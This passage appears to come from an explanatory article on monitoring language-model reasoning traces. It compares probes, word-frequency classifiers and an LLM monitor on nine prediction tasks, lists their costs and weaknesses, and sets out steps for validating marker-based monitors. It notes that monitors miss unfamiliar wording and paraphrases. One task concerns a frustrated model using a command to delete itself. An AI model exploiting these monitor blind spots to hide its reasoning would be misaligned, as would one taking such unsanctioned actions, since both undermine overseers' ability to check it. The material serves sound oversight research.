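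| What the method must predict | Results on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is about to stop reasoning | Probes did very well (AUROC above 0.90); GPT-5.2 did worse than chance |
| Whether a frustrated model will use a command to delete itself | Two kinds of probe did best; word frequencies and GPT-5.2 were moderately above chance |
| How confident the model will later say it was | All methods were near chance |
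| Whether the user's opinion swayed the model | Word frequencies declined least; GPT-5.2 and probes fell to chance |
| Whether a professor's hint swayed the model | Best probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 0.46, word frequencies 0.40 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for the model | Most methods were barely above chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long or short for the question | GPT-5.2 did better than word frequencies and most probes |
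| How undecided the model is partway through | All methods typically did worse than guessing the average |
| Which earlier sentences to keep in a shortened trace | No method did particularly well |

The best method other than GPT-5.2 beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Word frequencies and one kind of probe scored clearly above chance on unfamiliar data, on average across the first seven tasks.

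GPT-5.2 did worst on the first task. Each test trace was cut off just before the model stated an answer. In half of the original traces, the model continued for a long time after that answer, as in the ice-cream trace. On unfamiliar data, GPT-5.2 predicted that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of cases. A reader can easily make the same mistake, taking "Therefore, the answer is 16" as the end of the reasoning when the next words are "But wait".

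These results are less favourable to word-based monitors than they may seem. Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks that GPT-5.2 would find hard, and most of these tasks don't resemble real monitoring, largely because language models already do well at real monitoring tasks. The classifiers also had far more training data. For the first task, they learned from 46,160 partial traces, while GPT-5.2 saw at most a handful of examples. The final test for that task had only 58 cases.

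A classifier's score can also stay stable on unfamiliar data because it was never better than chance. When predicting unusual answers, a classifier based on word frequencies kept 98% of its score, but that score went from 0.246 to 0.241, which is no better than chance. On the professor's hint, where the classifier had learned something useful, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.40. GPT-5.2 reads for meaning, but its score also fell, from 0.77 to 0.46.

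### What different monitors cost

| Monitor | What it needs | Running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search or word-frequency classifier | The text of the trace | Almost nothing | Misses unfamiliar wording |
| Language model that reads the trace | The text and a second model | The second model must process every trace | Results depend on the model and its instructions |
| Probe | The model's activations and labelled traces | A small calculation on numbers the model already produces | Most customers of commercial models can't get the activations |

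DEER falls between these types because it needs the probabilities of the tokens in its trial answers. Pandey and colleagues note that commercial services don't provide token probabilities for the reasoning text. A company could therefore run a tool like DEER on its own model, but its customers usually couldn't.

No type of monitor is the most reliable in general. Probes did best at predicting when a model would stop, but none was useful for predicting the model's later confidence on unfamiliar questions. Language models used as monitors can recognise a correction that contains no marker word, but two of them disagreed about whether reflection rose or fell during OLMo-3's training.

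A word search takes little compute, so it is most useful when combined with another method. In the example with 1,000 steps, a language model could read the 121 marked steps and the text around them, plus 100 unmarked steps chosen at random. These 221 steps are under a quarter of the total, and the random sample would give at least a rough warning if the word search had begun to miss more changes.

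### How to validate a marker-based monitor

Anyone who wants to rely on markers should test them on the same model, tasks and settings they will use in practice. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Label a random sample of steps by meaning. At least two people should decide separately whether each step revises earlier work, without using the word list. It helps to hide the opening marker, as Kou and colleagues did for one of their labelling models, so that the word can't influence the label. Their human experts agreed on labels through discussion, which makes it impossible to say how often they would have disagreed at first.

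2. Measure recall with enough unmarked steps. In the example above, a sample of 100 unmarked steps has about a 50% chance of containing none of the missed changes. Even if 300 unmarked steps contained no changes, the true rate could still be about 1%. That would mean about nine missed changes among 879 steps, and a recall of only 73%.

3. Test paraphrases. Remove "Wait" from real corrections, add it to routine calculations, and replace it with phrases that aren't on the list. If the monitor's score for "7 times 12 is 84, not 74" depends mainly on whether "Wait" comes first, the monitor is responding to the word instead of the correction.

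4. Check effects by resampling. Measure the counterfactual importance of some marked and some unmarked steps, including unclear cases. In their test of when a model would stop, Ivanova and colleagues kept only traces where at least 45 of 50 continuations agreed, which gives reliable labels but probably makes the test easier than real use.

5. Repeat the tests after every model update, and after any change to the temperature, the type of task or the summariser. Planting arithmetic errors and counting the markers that follow is a cheap first check because it needs no human labels. For early stopping, Dong and colleagues recommend regularly letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers, and recalibrating if stopping early has lost more correct answers than the operator allows.
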